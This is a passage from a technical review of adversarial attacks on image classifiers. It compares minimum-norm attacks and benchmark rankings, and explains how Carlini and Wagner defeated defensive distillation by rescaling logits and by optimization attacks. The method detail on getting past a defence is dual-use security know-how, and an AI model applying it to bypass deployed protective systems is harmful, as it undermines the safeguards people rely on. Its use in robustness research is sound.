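The 12% figure may be too favourable for the ordinary network. The attack's average distance was 0.063 over all 90 L∞ runs but 0.042 over the 38 that finished, so the other 52 must have averaged about 0.078. The exact results therefore come mostly from images that were easy to attack. The experiment also left out L2 and L0, the two distances for which Carlini and Wagner's improvements were largest.

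An attack that overshoots the smallest perturbation by a similar amount everywhere can still give a correct comparison of two networks. In the 35 L∞ runs that finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average exact minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The average Carlini-Wagner distance rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, adversarial training brought the closest adversarial example nearer.

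### Faster minimum-norm attacks

The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack uses much of its computation to find the constant c, because it runs gradient descent separately for each value it tries. Two later attacks don't use c and instead adjust the size of the perturbation during a single run.

Decoupled direction and norm (DDN), an L2 attack from 2019, controls the length of the change separately from its direction. Each step moves the change along the gradient by an amount independent of the gradient's size, then rescales the whole change to a set length. The attack slightly reduces the length for the next step if the new image fools the network, and slightly increases it otherwise. The image stays close to the boundary while the direction improves. In the two-feature example, the gradient gives the right direction immediately. With a starting length of 1 and adjustments of 5%, the length would drop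 below the minimum of 0.316 at the 23rd reduction, then move back and forth across it. The attack keeps the shortest change that succeeded.

The fast minimum-norm (FMN) attack, from 2021, works for L0, L1, L2 and L∞. It saves steps by first estimating the distance to the boundary, assuming that the network is linear near the image. In the two-feature example under L∞, moving both values by ε closes 4ε of a gap of 1, so the first estimate is 0.25, which is exactly right. On a real network, the estimate is only a starting point. FMN allows any change within the current limit, lowers the limit after a success and raises it after a failure. These adjustments shrink during the run, so the limit settles near the distance to the boundary.

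### The AttackBench ranking

AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, limits every attack to 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or one backward pass through the network. This allows about 1,000 steps of gradient descent. The team tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, all untargeted, on the full CIFAR-10 test set and on 5,000 ImageNet images. The CIFAR-10 tests used one undefended network and four defended ones, and the ImageNet tests used one undefended network and three adversarially trained ones.

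Since nobody knows the true minima for these networks, the benchmark replaces them with d*, the smallest distance that any of the attacks found for an image. Let ε₀ be the largest d* among the images. If an attack finds distances d, the area-based score that Cinà and colleagues define is equivalent to

score = Σ max(ε₀ − d, 0) / Σ (ε₀ − d*),

with both sums over the images that the network originally classifies correctly. Suppose there are two images with d* of 1 and 2. An attack that finds 1.2 and 2 scores 0.8/1, or 80%, even though its total distance is only 7% too large. An attack that always succeeds, but only at distances beyond ε₀, scores zero.

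The team averaged the scores over the networks. These were the five best attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Rank | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DDN, 92.9% | Targeted APGD, 97.6% |
| 2 | APGD, 92.9% | APGD, 97.5% |
| 3 | Targeted APGD, 92.2% | Iterative gradient sign, 94.6% |
| 4 | PDGD, 91.7% | PGD, 93.2% |
| 5 | FMN, 90.8% | PDPGD, 90.8% |

APGD (auto-projected gradient descent) is a fixed-budget attack that adapts its step size. Its targeted version tries several wrong classes and keeps the best result. The benchmark finds minimal distances for fixed-budget attacks by running them at ten values of ε, chosen first by doubling or halving and then by binary search. PGD is a close relative of iterative gradient sign. PDGD and PDPGD are primal-dual methods, which adjust the weight on misclassification while they search for the perturbation. On ImageNet, DDN again came first for L2, ahead of targeted APGD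 at 98.1%. Targeted APGD led for L∞ with 99.2%, followed by PDPGD with 98.2%.

The top-ranked attacks perform almost equally well. Iterative gradient sign, which beat the Carlini-Wagner attack in one cell of the 2016 table, still ranks third for L∞. The Carlini-Wagner attacks are not in the top five for either distance. The next table compares their implementation in AdvLib, one of the libraries in the benchmark, with the winning attacks on each CIFAR-10 network.

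| CIFAR-10 network | L2: DDN | L2: Carlini-Wagner | L∞: targeted APGD | L∞: Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0% | 96.0% | 99.5% | 61.0% |
| Certified defence | 88.7% | 58.2% | 97.6% | 77.0% |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 97.9% | 81.3% | 96.2% | 0.6% |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 83.2% | 79.0% | 94.7% | 81.4% |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 96.6% | 94.4% | 99.8% | 94.9% |
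| Average | 92.9% | 81.8% | 97.6% | 63.0% |

The L2 attack comes close to DDN on the undefended network and one of the adversarially trained ones, but does much worse on two others. The L∞ attack has an odd result of 0.6% on the third network, which it fooled on every image, but almost always with changes larger than ε₀.

These scores describe shortened versions of the Carlini-Wagner attacks. Cinà and colleagues cut the number of steps so that the search for c and the gradient descent fit within 2,000 queries. The original L2 settings use 200,000 steps, which would take about 400,000 queries. The ranking is therefore good evidence that newer attacks get closer with limited computation, but little evidence of which attack would get closest with unlimited time.

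Implementation also makes a large difference. Across the five libraries with a Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, the average score on CIFAR-10 ranged from 65% to 82%. On the network with adversarial training for unseen attacks, the CleverHans version scored 95.2% and the TorchAttacks version 44.8%. APGD varied even more on ImageNet, where AdvLib's version scored 95.9% for L2 and the original code 36.2%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original code used cross-entropy as its loss, while AdvLib used a ratio of logit differences. The gap fits Carlini and Wagner's finding that the choice of penalty matters, although the benchmark did not isolate the effect of the loss.

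Nearly all the leading attacks make the length of each step independent of the size of the gradient, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size. Only a few of the leading attacks use Adam or momentum, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack relies on Adam to compensate for very large or very small gradients.

### Combining attacks

No attack scored 100%, because different attacks find the smallest change on different images. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, July 2026) therefore looked for the best combination of attacks within a total budget of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. It ranks combinations rather than single attacks, and its candidates did not include the Carlini-Wagner attacks.

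They used 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. They chose the combinations using 17 of the networks and tested them on the other 13. The selection starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack raises the average AttackBench score most per extra query. It can also use queries for random restarts or for runs aimed at one of the nine most probable wrong classes.

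The selected attacks differ from the AttackBench leaders. For L2, the combinations contain PDGD, a new minimum-norm version of APGD, and ALMA, an attack based on augmented Lagrangians. DDN, the best single attack for L2, received no queries. ALMA had scored 98.9% on AttackBench's undefended CIFAR-10 network but only 37.6% on the one that obscures gradients. An unreliable attack can still be useful in a combination because the others make up for its failures, and a reliable one may find nothing that the others miss. For L∞, the combinations consist of FMN and the new version of APGD, plus PDPGD at 12,000 queries.

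Scionis and colleagues compared the combinations with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that the RobustBench leaderboard uses to rank defences. The average scores on the 13 test networks were as follows:

| Distance | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| L∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

With 12,000 queries, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 networks for L2 and on 10 for L∞. AutoAttack works at a fixed perturbation budget ε, so the researchers had to run it at about ten values of ε and interpolate between them. At the single ε that AutoAttack normally uses, the L2 combination matched or beat it on all 13 networks, lowering their accuracy by a further 1.5 percentage points on average. The L∞ combination matched or beat it on only 5, and AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average. AutoAttack also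 used fewer queries, averaging at most about 7,000 per image on each network.

A score of 99.6% is relative to the best result from the same pool of gradient-based attacks, with up to 1,000 queries per run, so the changes may not be within 0.4% of the true minimum. If all the attacks miss a closer adversarial example, as gradient descent did in the verifier experiment, the score does not account for it. Scionis and colleagues warn that their pool cannot faithfully test defences that obscure gradients.

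The ranking of defences can also depend on ε, the perturbation limit at which they are compared. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε in AutoAttack's L2 test, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. Comparing defences by the smallest perturbations that fool them avoids having to choose one ε.

Extra queries can only lower the estimated accuracy, so an evaluation can sometimes stop early. In one L∞ example, one network's accuracy after 4,000 queries was already lower at every distance than a second network's after 12,000. Scionis and colleagues therefore rejected the first network as less robust without running the other 8,000 queries. Strictly, this conclusion holds only for their set of attacks, because the second network's accuracy is also an upper bound and a stronger attack might lower it further.

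## Defensive distillation as it was proposed

Defensive distillation adapts an existing method for making networks smaller to train a classifier to resist adversarial examples. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) and tested it against JSMA, which four of the five had helped to design. On MNIST, it reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45%.

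### Soft labels and temperature

Distillation compresses a large network, or a group of networks, into a small one. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) train the small network on the probabilities that the large one assigns to every class. These probabilities are called *soft labels*, while a *hard label* gives only the correct class. Soft labels contain more information because they also show which mistakes are more plausible. For example, a network is far more likely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck than for a carrot, though both mistakes are unlikely.

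On an easy task the probabilities of the wrong classes are tiny. One handwritten 2 might have a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, while for another 2 the values are the other way round. Such small numbers hardly affect the training loss, so Hinton and colleagues raise the temperature T, which divides the logits before the softmax:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ / T)

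For three classes with logits 6, 2 and 1, the probabilities are as follows:

| Temperature | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.976 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.821 | 0.111 | 0.067 |
| 20 | 0.385 | 0.315 | 0.300 |
| 100 | 0.343 | 0.330 | 0.327 |

At T = 1 the soft label is almost a hard label. At T = 100 it is almost even, and the information is in the small deviations from one third, about 0.010, −0.003 and −0.007. These are nearly proportional to the distances of the three logits from their average of 3. Hinton and colleagues show that training on soft labels at high temperatures is therefore approximately the same as training the small network to match the large one's logits.

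In their MNIST experiment, the large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned from the large one's soft labels at T = 20, it made 74. In a speech-recognition experiment, a network trained on 3% of the data classified 44.5% of the test frames correctly with hard labels and 57.0% with soft labels. But the soft labels came from a network trained on all the data, so they carried information that the 3% did not contain.

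### The defensive procedure

Papernot and colleagues use two networks of the same shape, because they want robustness and not a smaller network. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the first network on hard labels, with the softmax at temperature T.
2. Run it on the training images, still at T, and record its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train the second network on the same images with these soft labels, again at T.
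4. Set the temperature of the second network to 1 and use it to classify new images.

The last step makes the probabilities more extreme but does not change which class the network predicts, because dividing every logit by the same number preserves their order. The defence requires no new architecture or adversarial training examples, and it does not slow down the finished classifier. The main extra work is training a second network.

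The benefit to the second network is less obvious. In the experiments by Hinton and colleagues, the soft labels came from a network that was larger or had seen more data. Here the first network has neither advantage. Papernot and colleagues show that the second network's training loss is lowest when its probabilities equal the first network's on every training image, so ideal training would reproduce the first network. They expect a difference in practice because training uses a finite number of images and finds only approximate solutions, but this doesn't explain why the difference should make the second network more robust.

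### Why soft labels might reduce overfitting

A network overfits when it learns details of its training images that do not help it with new ones. Papernot and colleagues argue that hard labels encourage this. With a hard label for class t, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network gives class t a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Training therefore pushes the network towards certainty, even when an image of an 8 contains shapes typical of a 3.

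With soft labels, the loss for the second network, Fᵈ, is

−Σᵢ F(x)ᵢ · log Fᵈ(x)ᵢ,

which gives every class its own target. Suppose that the first network gives a badly written 7 a probability of 0.6 of being a 7 and 0.4 of being a 1. The second network then learns that the image resembles both digits. Papernot and colleagues expected this to make it fit individual images less tightly and generalise better to inputs outside the training set, including adversarial ones.

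Papernot and colleagues support this with a theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that gives two conditions for a training method to generalise. As the training set grows, the method's average loss on that set must approach the lowest achievable value. The method must also be stable, meaning that replacing one training example has a vanishing effect on the loss for any input. Papernot and colleagues argue that at a suitable temperature, replacing one training image barely changes the soft labels, which makes the method stable. They take the first condition to hold because training minimises the average loss.

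The theorem has a proof, but its application to defensive distillation does not. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that they "did not strictly prove" better generalisation, and that training a deep network may not find the lowest loss. The stability argument also has a gap, because similar labels need not produce similar networks. At very high temperatures the labels are stable mainly because they are all close to 1/N, where N is the number of classes, whatever the training data.

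Even a complete proof would concern the average loss on new images from the same source as the training data, whereas an attacker chooses images deliberately. According to Carlini and Wagner, the hope behind the defence was that adversarial examples lie in "blind spots" of a highly nonlinear network, so that less overfitting might remove them. If adversarial examples instead arise because networks are too linear, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, there is less reason to expect soft labels to help. Papernot and colleagues themselves write that adversarial examples "are not a traditional overfitting problem", and give this as their reason for not comparing the defence with standard methods against overfitting.

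Later work on generalisation also gives only modest support. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) analyses distillation between two models of the same kind in a simplified mathematical setting. Under some conditions, soft labels gave slightly lower ordinary classification error than hard labels from the same teacher. The study did not measure robustness.

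### The effect of temperature on derivatives

The second argument concerns the Jacobian, which JSMA uses to choose pixels. Differentiating the softmax at temperature T gives

∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (Fᵢ / T) · Σₗ Fₗ · (∂Zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂Zₗ/∂xⱼ).

The factor 1/T appears because the softmax receives Z/T instead of Z. Papernot and colleagues conclude that, for fixed logits, raising the temperature reduces the absolute value of every entry in the Jacobian.

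This is true in the limit. Because the probabilities never exceed 1, no entry can be larger than 1/T times the largest difference between two logit derivatives, so all the entries approach zero as T grows. But an entry can grow before it shrinks. In the example with logits 6, 2 and 1, suppose brightening a pixel raises the second logit at a rate of 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The probability of class 2 then rises at a rate of F₂(1 − F₂)/T, which is 0.018 at T = 1, 0.049 at T = 2, 0.011 at T = 20 and 0.002 at T = 100.

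The rate nearly triples between T = 1 and T = 2, because at T = 1 the softmax gives one class a probability so close to 1 that its output hardly responds to the pixel. The rate falls below its value at T = 1 only above about T = 12. A higher temperature therefore doesn't always reduce sensitivity as claimed, although the formula is correct.

A bigger problem is that the finished network runs at T = 1. If the logits are fixed, returning the temperature to 1 exactly reverses the higher temperature's effect on the derivatives. Papernot and colleagues assume that training at T encodes the lower sensitivity in the weights, so it persists at T = 1. They call this an intuition that matches their experiments and say it needs further formal analysis. The derivation can't support it because it doesn't account for how training at a different temperature changes the logits.

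### From small gradients to robustness

The last step of the argument is that smaller gradients force an attacker to make larger changes to the input. Papernot and colleagues assume this. They reason that if a small change to the input has a large effect on the output, adversarial examples are easy to find, so a defence should reduce that effect.

The premise holds only if the gradients stay small all the way to the class boundary. In the toy AND network, the output is nearly flat on both sides of a sharp spike in the derivative, so a point can have a tiny gradient and still be close to the boundary.

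*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) gives conditions that guarantee a minimum size for adversarial changes. Suppose that the network classifies correctly whenever its loss is below ℓ₀, and that the size of the loss gradient is at most L at every input. Then the smallest adversarial change to an image x has a size of at least (ℓ₀ − ℓ(x))/L, where ℓ(x) is the loss on x. Small gradients at the test images alone do not give this bound, because L must hold for all inputs.

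*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) makes the same point in terms of curvature, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the input changes. A network with high curvature can have small gradients at an image and large ones nearby, which gives an illusion of robustness. Papernot and colleagues similarly warn, in their requirements for a good defence, that limiting a network's sensitivity to infinitesimal changes constrains it only very near the training examples.

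### Success rates at different temperatures

Papernot and colleagues trained a nine-layer network for MNIST and a wider one for CIFAR-10. Without distillation, their accuracies were 99.51% and 80.95%. For each temperature, the researchers used JSMA to perturb 100 random test images toward each of the nine wrong classes, for 900 attempts per network. They used JSMA-F, the version based on softmax outputs, and kept the earlier limit of 112 changed values, which is 14.3% of the values in an MNIST image and 3.6% of those in a CIFAR-10 image.

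| Distillation temperature | JSMA success, CIFAR-10 | JSMA success, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89% | 95.89% |
| 1 | 92.78% | 91% |
| 2 | 87.67% | 82.23% |
| 5 | 67% | 24.67% |
| 10 | 47.56% | 6.78% |
| 20 | 18.23% | 1.34% |
| 30 | 13.23% | 1.44% |
| 40 | 9.34% | 0.45% |
| 50 | 6.23% | 1.45% |
| 100 | 5.11% | 0.45% |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures for CIFAR-10 at T = 20, a fall from 89.9% to 16.76%, but the pattern is the same. On MNIST the success rate levels off at about T = 20. At higher temperatures it varies between 4 and 13 successes out of 900, a range too small to show which temperature is best.

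Papernot and colleagues suggest that the rate levels off once the probabilities are almost even. On CIFAR-10, the highest probability averaged 0.72 at T = 1, 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40. If the probabilities were completely even, each would be 0.10.

Distillation alone, at T = 1, did little. On MNIST it lowered the attack's success rate by about five percentage points, and on CIFAR-10 the rate was higher than without distillation. The large effect appeared only as the temperature rose. A higher temperature softens the labels, but it also changes the softmax through which the network trains. Training on hard labels at a high temperature would help separate the two effects, but the paper reports no such test.

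Papernot and colleagues tested a simpler kind of soft label by training the MNIST network with a target of 0.9 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. JSMA still succeeded 86% of the time, which they attribute to the labels' lack of information about how the classes resemble each other. The result at T = 1 counts against this explanation, because those labels contained such information, although in very small probabilities, and the attack succeeded even more often, at 91%.

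In their 2016 follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel tested the fast gradient sign method on all 10,000 MNIST test images with ε = 0.3. The attack's success rate fell from 88.03% without distillation to below 1.5% at T = 100. This extends the result to a second attack, but that attack also relies on gradients of the network's output or loss. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that networks trained at higher temperatures better resist untargeted attacks, but these attacks are also gradient-based.

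The original paper acknowledges that attacks using L-BFGS, the fast gradient sign method or genetic algorithms might still work against the defence. It also argues that knowing about the defence would not clearly help an attacker, because existing attacks are "approximately optimal" for any model. JSMA, a greedy search, is not approximately optimal. Carlini and Wagner object that stopping a suboptimal attack does not imply that a defence will stop other attacks.

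### Accuracy and confidence

Defensive distillation had little effect on accuracy. On MNIST, accuracy fell by less than 1.28 percentage points at every temperature tested, and at T = 20 it was 99.05%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by at most 1.37 points and sometimes rose, reaching 81.39% at T = 20. Carlini and Wagner's own MNIST networks were 99.1% accurate with distillation at T = 100 and 99.4% accurate without it.

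Papernot and colleagues recommend choosing the temperature by experiment, to balance accuracy against resistance to attack. Even ordinary distillation still has no simple rule for choosing it. Frank and Davis (2026) write in *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation* that people commonly search over a grid of values or copy one from earlier work.

The defence also made the CIFAR-10 network more confident. Papernot and colleagues averaged the probability of the predicted class over the test set, counting each misclassified image as zero. The average rose from 71.85% at T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20. Since the network was 81.39% accurate at T = 20, the average probability for its correct predictions must have been about 99.6%. This higher confidence fits poorly with the argument that soft labels help by preventing overconfidence, but Papernot and colleagues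 present it as an advantage.

### Measured gradients

To test whether the gradients had shrunk, Papernot and colleagues computed the average size of the Jacobian's entries for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Without distillation, the average was above 0.001 for 4,763 images and below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8. With distillation at T = 100, it was above 0.001 for 172 images and below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908. They describe this as a reduction by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

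The reduction is far larger than the derivation would predict. The factor 1/T accounts for a reduction of roughly a hundredfold at T = 100, and only if it still applies when T is returned to 1, so something else must have produced nearly all of the effect. The calculations also used 32-bit arithmetic, in which numbers below 10⁻⁴⁰ are barely distinguishable from zero. Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, later accepted that the defence masked gradients.

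### How the robustness estimate works

Papernot and colleagues define a network's robustness as the average size of the smallest change that makes it misclassify an image:

ρ(F) = E[Δ(x, F)], where Δ(x, F) = min { ‖δ‖ : C(x + δ) ≠ C(x) }.

The average is over images from the source that the network is meant to classify. Nobody could compute the true minimum for these networks, so the researchers approximated it with JSMA. They ran it on all 10,000 test images with each of the nine wrong classes as the target, took the smallest number of changed values for each image, and averaged the results.

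| Network | Without distillation | With distillation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, T = 20 | 1.55% of values (about 12) | 13.79% (about 108) | 790% |
| CIFAR-10, T = 50 | 0.39% of values (about 12) | 2.56% (about 79) | 556% |

These figures measure how many values JSMA changed, so they are only upper bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that a security guarantee needs a lower bound. If a defence makes the attack less effective, the estimate rises even if the nearest adversarial example is as close as before.

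The limit of 112 changed values makes the MNIST figure especially doubtful. At T = 20, JSMA succeeded in only 1.34% of attempts. With nine attempts per image, it succeeded on at most about 12% of images, so the rest have no measured distance. Papernot and colleagues do not say how they counted those images. If they recorded each failure as 112 changed values, the average would be close to 14.3%, and they reported 13.79%. The 790% increase may therefore mostly reflect the limit at which they stopped the attack.

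## Why defensive distillation failed

Defensive distillation stopped JSMA by making gradients too small for the computer to store, but adversarial examples still existed almost as close to the original inputs as before. In July and August 2016, Carlini and Wagner broke the defence in three ways. They rescaled the distilled network's logits so that a modified JSMA worked again, ran their own three attacks directly on the network, and fooled it with adversarial examples made on an ordinary network.

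### Why the logits grow

Training at temperature T divides the logits by T before the softmax. At T = 100, a network with logits 100·Z therefore produces the same probabilities and training loss as an ordinary network with logits Z. Training still pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger. Setting the temperature back to 1 removes the division but leaves the large logits in place. The finished network then behaves roughly like an ordinary network running at a temperature of 0.01.

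Carlini and Wagner checked whether distillation makes the logits larger by adding up their absolute values for each image. The sum averaged 5.8 on the ordinary network and 482 on the network distilled at T = 100, about 83 times as large. The sums varied widely between images, with standard deviations of 6.4 and 457 respectively.

The larger logits explain why distillation made the network more confident and shrank its gradients by far more than the original derivation predicted.

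Papernot and colleagues' gradient measurements are hard to reconcile with the claim that high temperatures produce almost even labels. They reported that the highest probability on CIFAR-10 averaged only 0.11 at T = 40. With ten classes, that corresponds to a gap of about 4 between the highest logit and the others, which is an ordinary size. A network trained to reproduce such labels would have ordinary gradients at T = 1. But they found that most gradients after distillation at T = 100 were below 10⁻⁴⁰, which requires much larger gaps. This supports Carlini and Wagner's account, in which distillation enlarges the logits. The average of 0.11 may come from raising the temperature of a network whose logits had not grown, but Papernot and colleagues do not explain how they obtained it.

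### How the gradients vanish

Suppose that only the current class and the target matter, and that the current class's logit is ahead by g. The target's probability is

Fₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(g)),

and it rises at a rate of Fₜ(1 − Fₜ) per unit of gap closed. For a gap of 4, the probability is 0.018 and the rate is also about 0.018, which is easily large enough to use. If distillation makes the gap 400, the rate is about exp(−400), or 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the rate as zero. The logits of the distilled network also respond about 100 times more strongly to each pixel, but multiplying zero by 100 doesn't help.

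| Gap on the ordinary network | Rate | Gap after distillation | Rate | Stored in 32 bits as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.235 | 50 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |
| 1 | 0.197 | 100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | about 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 2 | 0.105 | 200 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 0 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 400 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 0 |

The rate becomes zero once the gap exceeds about 104. On the ordinary network this corresponds to a gap of only 1.04, where the target still has a 26% probability. The distilled network therefore has no usable softmax gradient even for images that an ordinary network would be quite unsure about.

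Papernot and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic so they could run their calculations on graphics processors. The 64-bit format can store numbers down to about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so it could represent the derivative for a gap of 400. But JSMA-F multiplies two such derivatives to score each pair of pixels, and the product, around 10⁻³⁴⁴, would round to zero even in 64 bits.

According to Carlini and Wagner, JSMA-F, L-BFGS and DeepFool all fail because of these zero gradients. The L-BFGS loss for the target class, −log Fₜ, still falls at a rate of almost 1 when the gap is 400, but a program that computes Fₜ first gets zero and can't compute a useful gradient from its logarithm. L-BFGS no longer failed when Carlini and Wagner replaced this loss with the logit difference. They say that dividing the logits by T before the softmax would also fix the problem.

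### Why JSMA-Z also fails

JSMA-Z uses the derivatives of the logits, so the softmax cannot make those derivatives vanish. Carlini and Wagner attribute its failure against distilled networks to the equal weight it gives every non-target class. It can reject a helpful pixel because of that pixel's effect on a class that has no chance of being predicted.

Carlini and Wagner argue that distillation magnifies this weakness. When the logits are 100 times larger, slight variations in very unlikely classes become large, which can stop the attack from changing any pixels.

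However, the size of the logits cannot be the whole explanation. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies α and β by 100 for every pair of pixels. Their signs stay the same and every score grows by a factor of 10,000, so the same pair still scores highest. JSMA-Z would therefore choose the same pixels and succeed just as often on a network that differed from the ordinary one only in the scale of its logits.

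Distillation must therefore also change how the logits of different classes vary relative to each other, perhaps by making the logits of unlikely classes more sensitive to the image. Carlini and Wagner did not measure this, and they give no separate success rate for JSMA-Z on distilled networks. The cause of JSMA-Z's failure is less certain than the cause of JSMA-F's, which follows directly from the arithmetic.

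### The first break: rescaling the logits

In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner showed that small changes to JSMA were enough to defeat the defence on MNIST. They made three:

1. Divide the logits by T before applying the softmax, giving F̂(x) = softmax(Z(x)/T).
2. Take derivatives of F̂ instead of the logits.
3. Choose the single pixel with the largest α − β, instead of the pair with the largest −α · β.

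Dividing the logits by 100 shrinks a gap of 400 back to 4 but does not change which logit is highest, so F̂ and the real network assign the same label to every image. An adversarial example found with F̂ therefore works on the real network at T = 1. The attacker only has to know the temperature or guess a number large enough to make the gradients usable.

Carlini and Wagner write the new selection rule as

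p* = arg maxₚ (2 · ∂F̂ₜ/∂xₚ − Σⱼ ∂F̂ⱼ/∂xₚ),

where the sum covers all ten classes. This is simply α − β, because β is the sum minus α. The derivatives of softmax probabilities add up to zero, so the second term disappears. The factor of 2 does not affect the choice, which leaves

p* = arg maxₚ ∂F̂ₜ/∂xₚ.

The attack changes whichever pixel raises the target's probability fastest. With probabilities, the original product rule would usually choose the same pixel, but Carlini and Wagner report slightly better results with the difference rule. In exact arithmetic, the two rules can disagree only when no remaining pixel would raise the target's probability. The product rule then gives every pixel a score of zero, while the difference rule picks the pixel that lowers the probability least.

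The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images at T = 100, changing 36.4 pixels on average. JSMA-F had succeeded in 0.45% of attempts against the same defence at the same temperature. Carlini and Wagner also confirmed that their attack worked at other temperatures from 1 to 100.

On an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded only 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Distillation therefore appeared to make the network easier to attack, but Carlini and Wagner warn that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks. They do not say whether they also divided the ordinary network's logits by 100. If they did, the probabilities would have been almost even, and the attack would have shared JSMA-Z's weakness of giving every rival class nearly the same weight.

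The original JSMA is a better comparison. Papernot and colleagues found that it succeeded in 95.89% of attempts on their undefended MNIST network, so an attack suited to each network succeeded about 96% of the time with or without the defence. Different teams built the networks, but such differences are far too small to explain the gap between 96.4% and 0.45%.

### The second break: the Carlini-Wagner attacks

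Carlini and Wagner's own attacks, published in August 2016, needed no such repair. Their penalty is the difference between logits, computed before the softmax. If all the logits grow by a factor of 100, so does the penalty, and the search for the constant c can compensate with a value 100 times smaller. In the two-feature example, the gap of 1 would become 100 and the smallest sufficient c would fall from 0.2 to 0.002, but the solution would still be (0.3, 0.1).

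Carlini and Wagner distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 at T = 100, using the same architectures as the original work. All three attacks succeeded on every image. The table compares the average distances with those for the ordinary networks.

| Distance and target | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, easiest | 8.5 | 10 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
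| L0, random | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L0, hardest | 33 | 36 | 24 | 29 |
| L2, easiest | 1.36 | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| L2, random | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L2, hardest | 2.60 | 2.9 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| L∞, easiest | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.0092 | 0.002 (as printed) |
| L∞, random | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| L∞, hardest | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.019 | 0.038 |

The printed value of 0.002 is almost certainly an error, because one intensity level is 0.0039. Even if a fifth of the images needed no change, the average would be at least about 0.003.

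Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "provides only marginal value". They report that the L0 and L2 attacks perform slightly worse on distilled networks than on ordinary ones, and that the L∞ attack performs about equally well. This description is fair for MNIST, where the average distances rose by between 8% and 25%, but on CIFAR-10 it fits only the L0 attack. With random targets on CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance rose by 82% and the average L∞ distance by 77%, and for the hardest targets the L∞ distance doubled.

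These increases are more than slight, but they don't make the defence effective. An L∞ distance of 0.023 on the distilled network is about six intensity levels out of 255, compared with about three on the ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues had used JSMA to estimate increases of 790% on MNIST and 556% on CIFAR-10. With the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack, the increases for the easiest target are only 18% and 25%.

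It is also unclear whether distillation caused the increase on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner give no results for repeated training runs, so how much two networks trained in the same way would differ is unknown. Distillation may have helped a little by reducing overfitting, since their ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 98% accurate on its training images but only 80% accurate on new ones. Attacks give only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so gradient descent may instead have missed closer examples on the distilled network.

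### Temperature and distance

If higher temperatures made networks more robust, adversarial examples would be further from the original inputs as the temperature rose. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked each with random targets. The success rate of their version of JSMA fell rapidly at higher temperatures, as originally reported. But the average distance found by their L2 attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

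This is the most direct evidence against the defence, because it tests temperature, the one setting that was supposed to control robustness. If the L2 distance does not depend on temperature, the 25% increase on MNIST probably comes from another part of the procedure, such as training a second network, or from chance differences between training runs.

The experiment covered only MNIST, so temperature may still have an effect on CIFAR-10, where the increase was larger. Even on MNIST, a correlation near zero rules out only a steady trend.

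### The third break: transfer from an ordinary network

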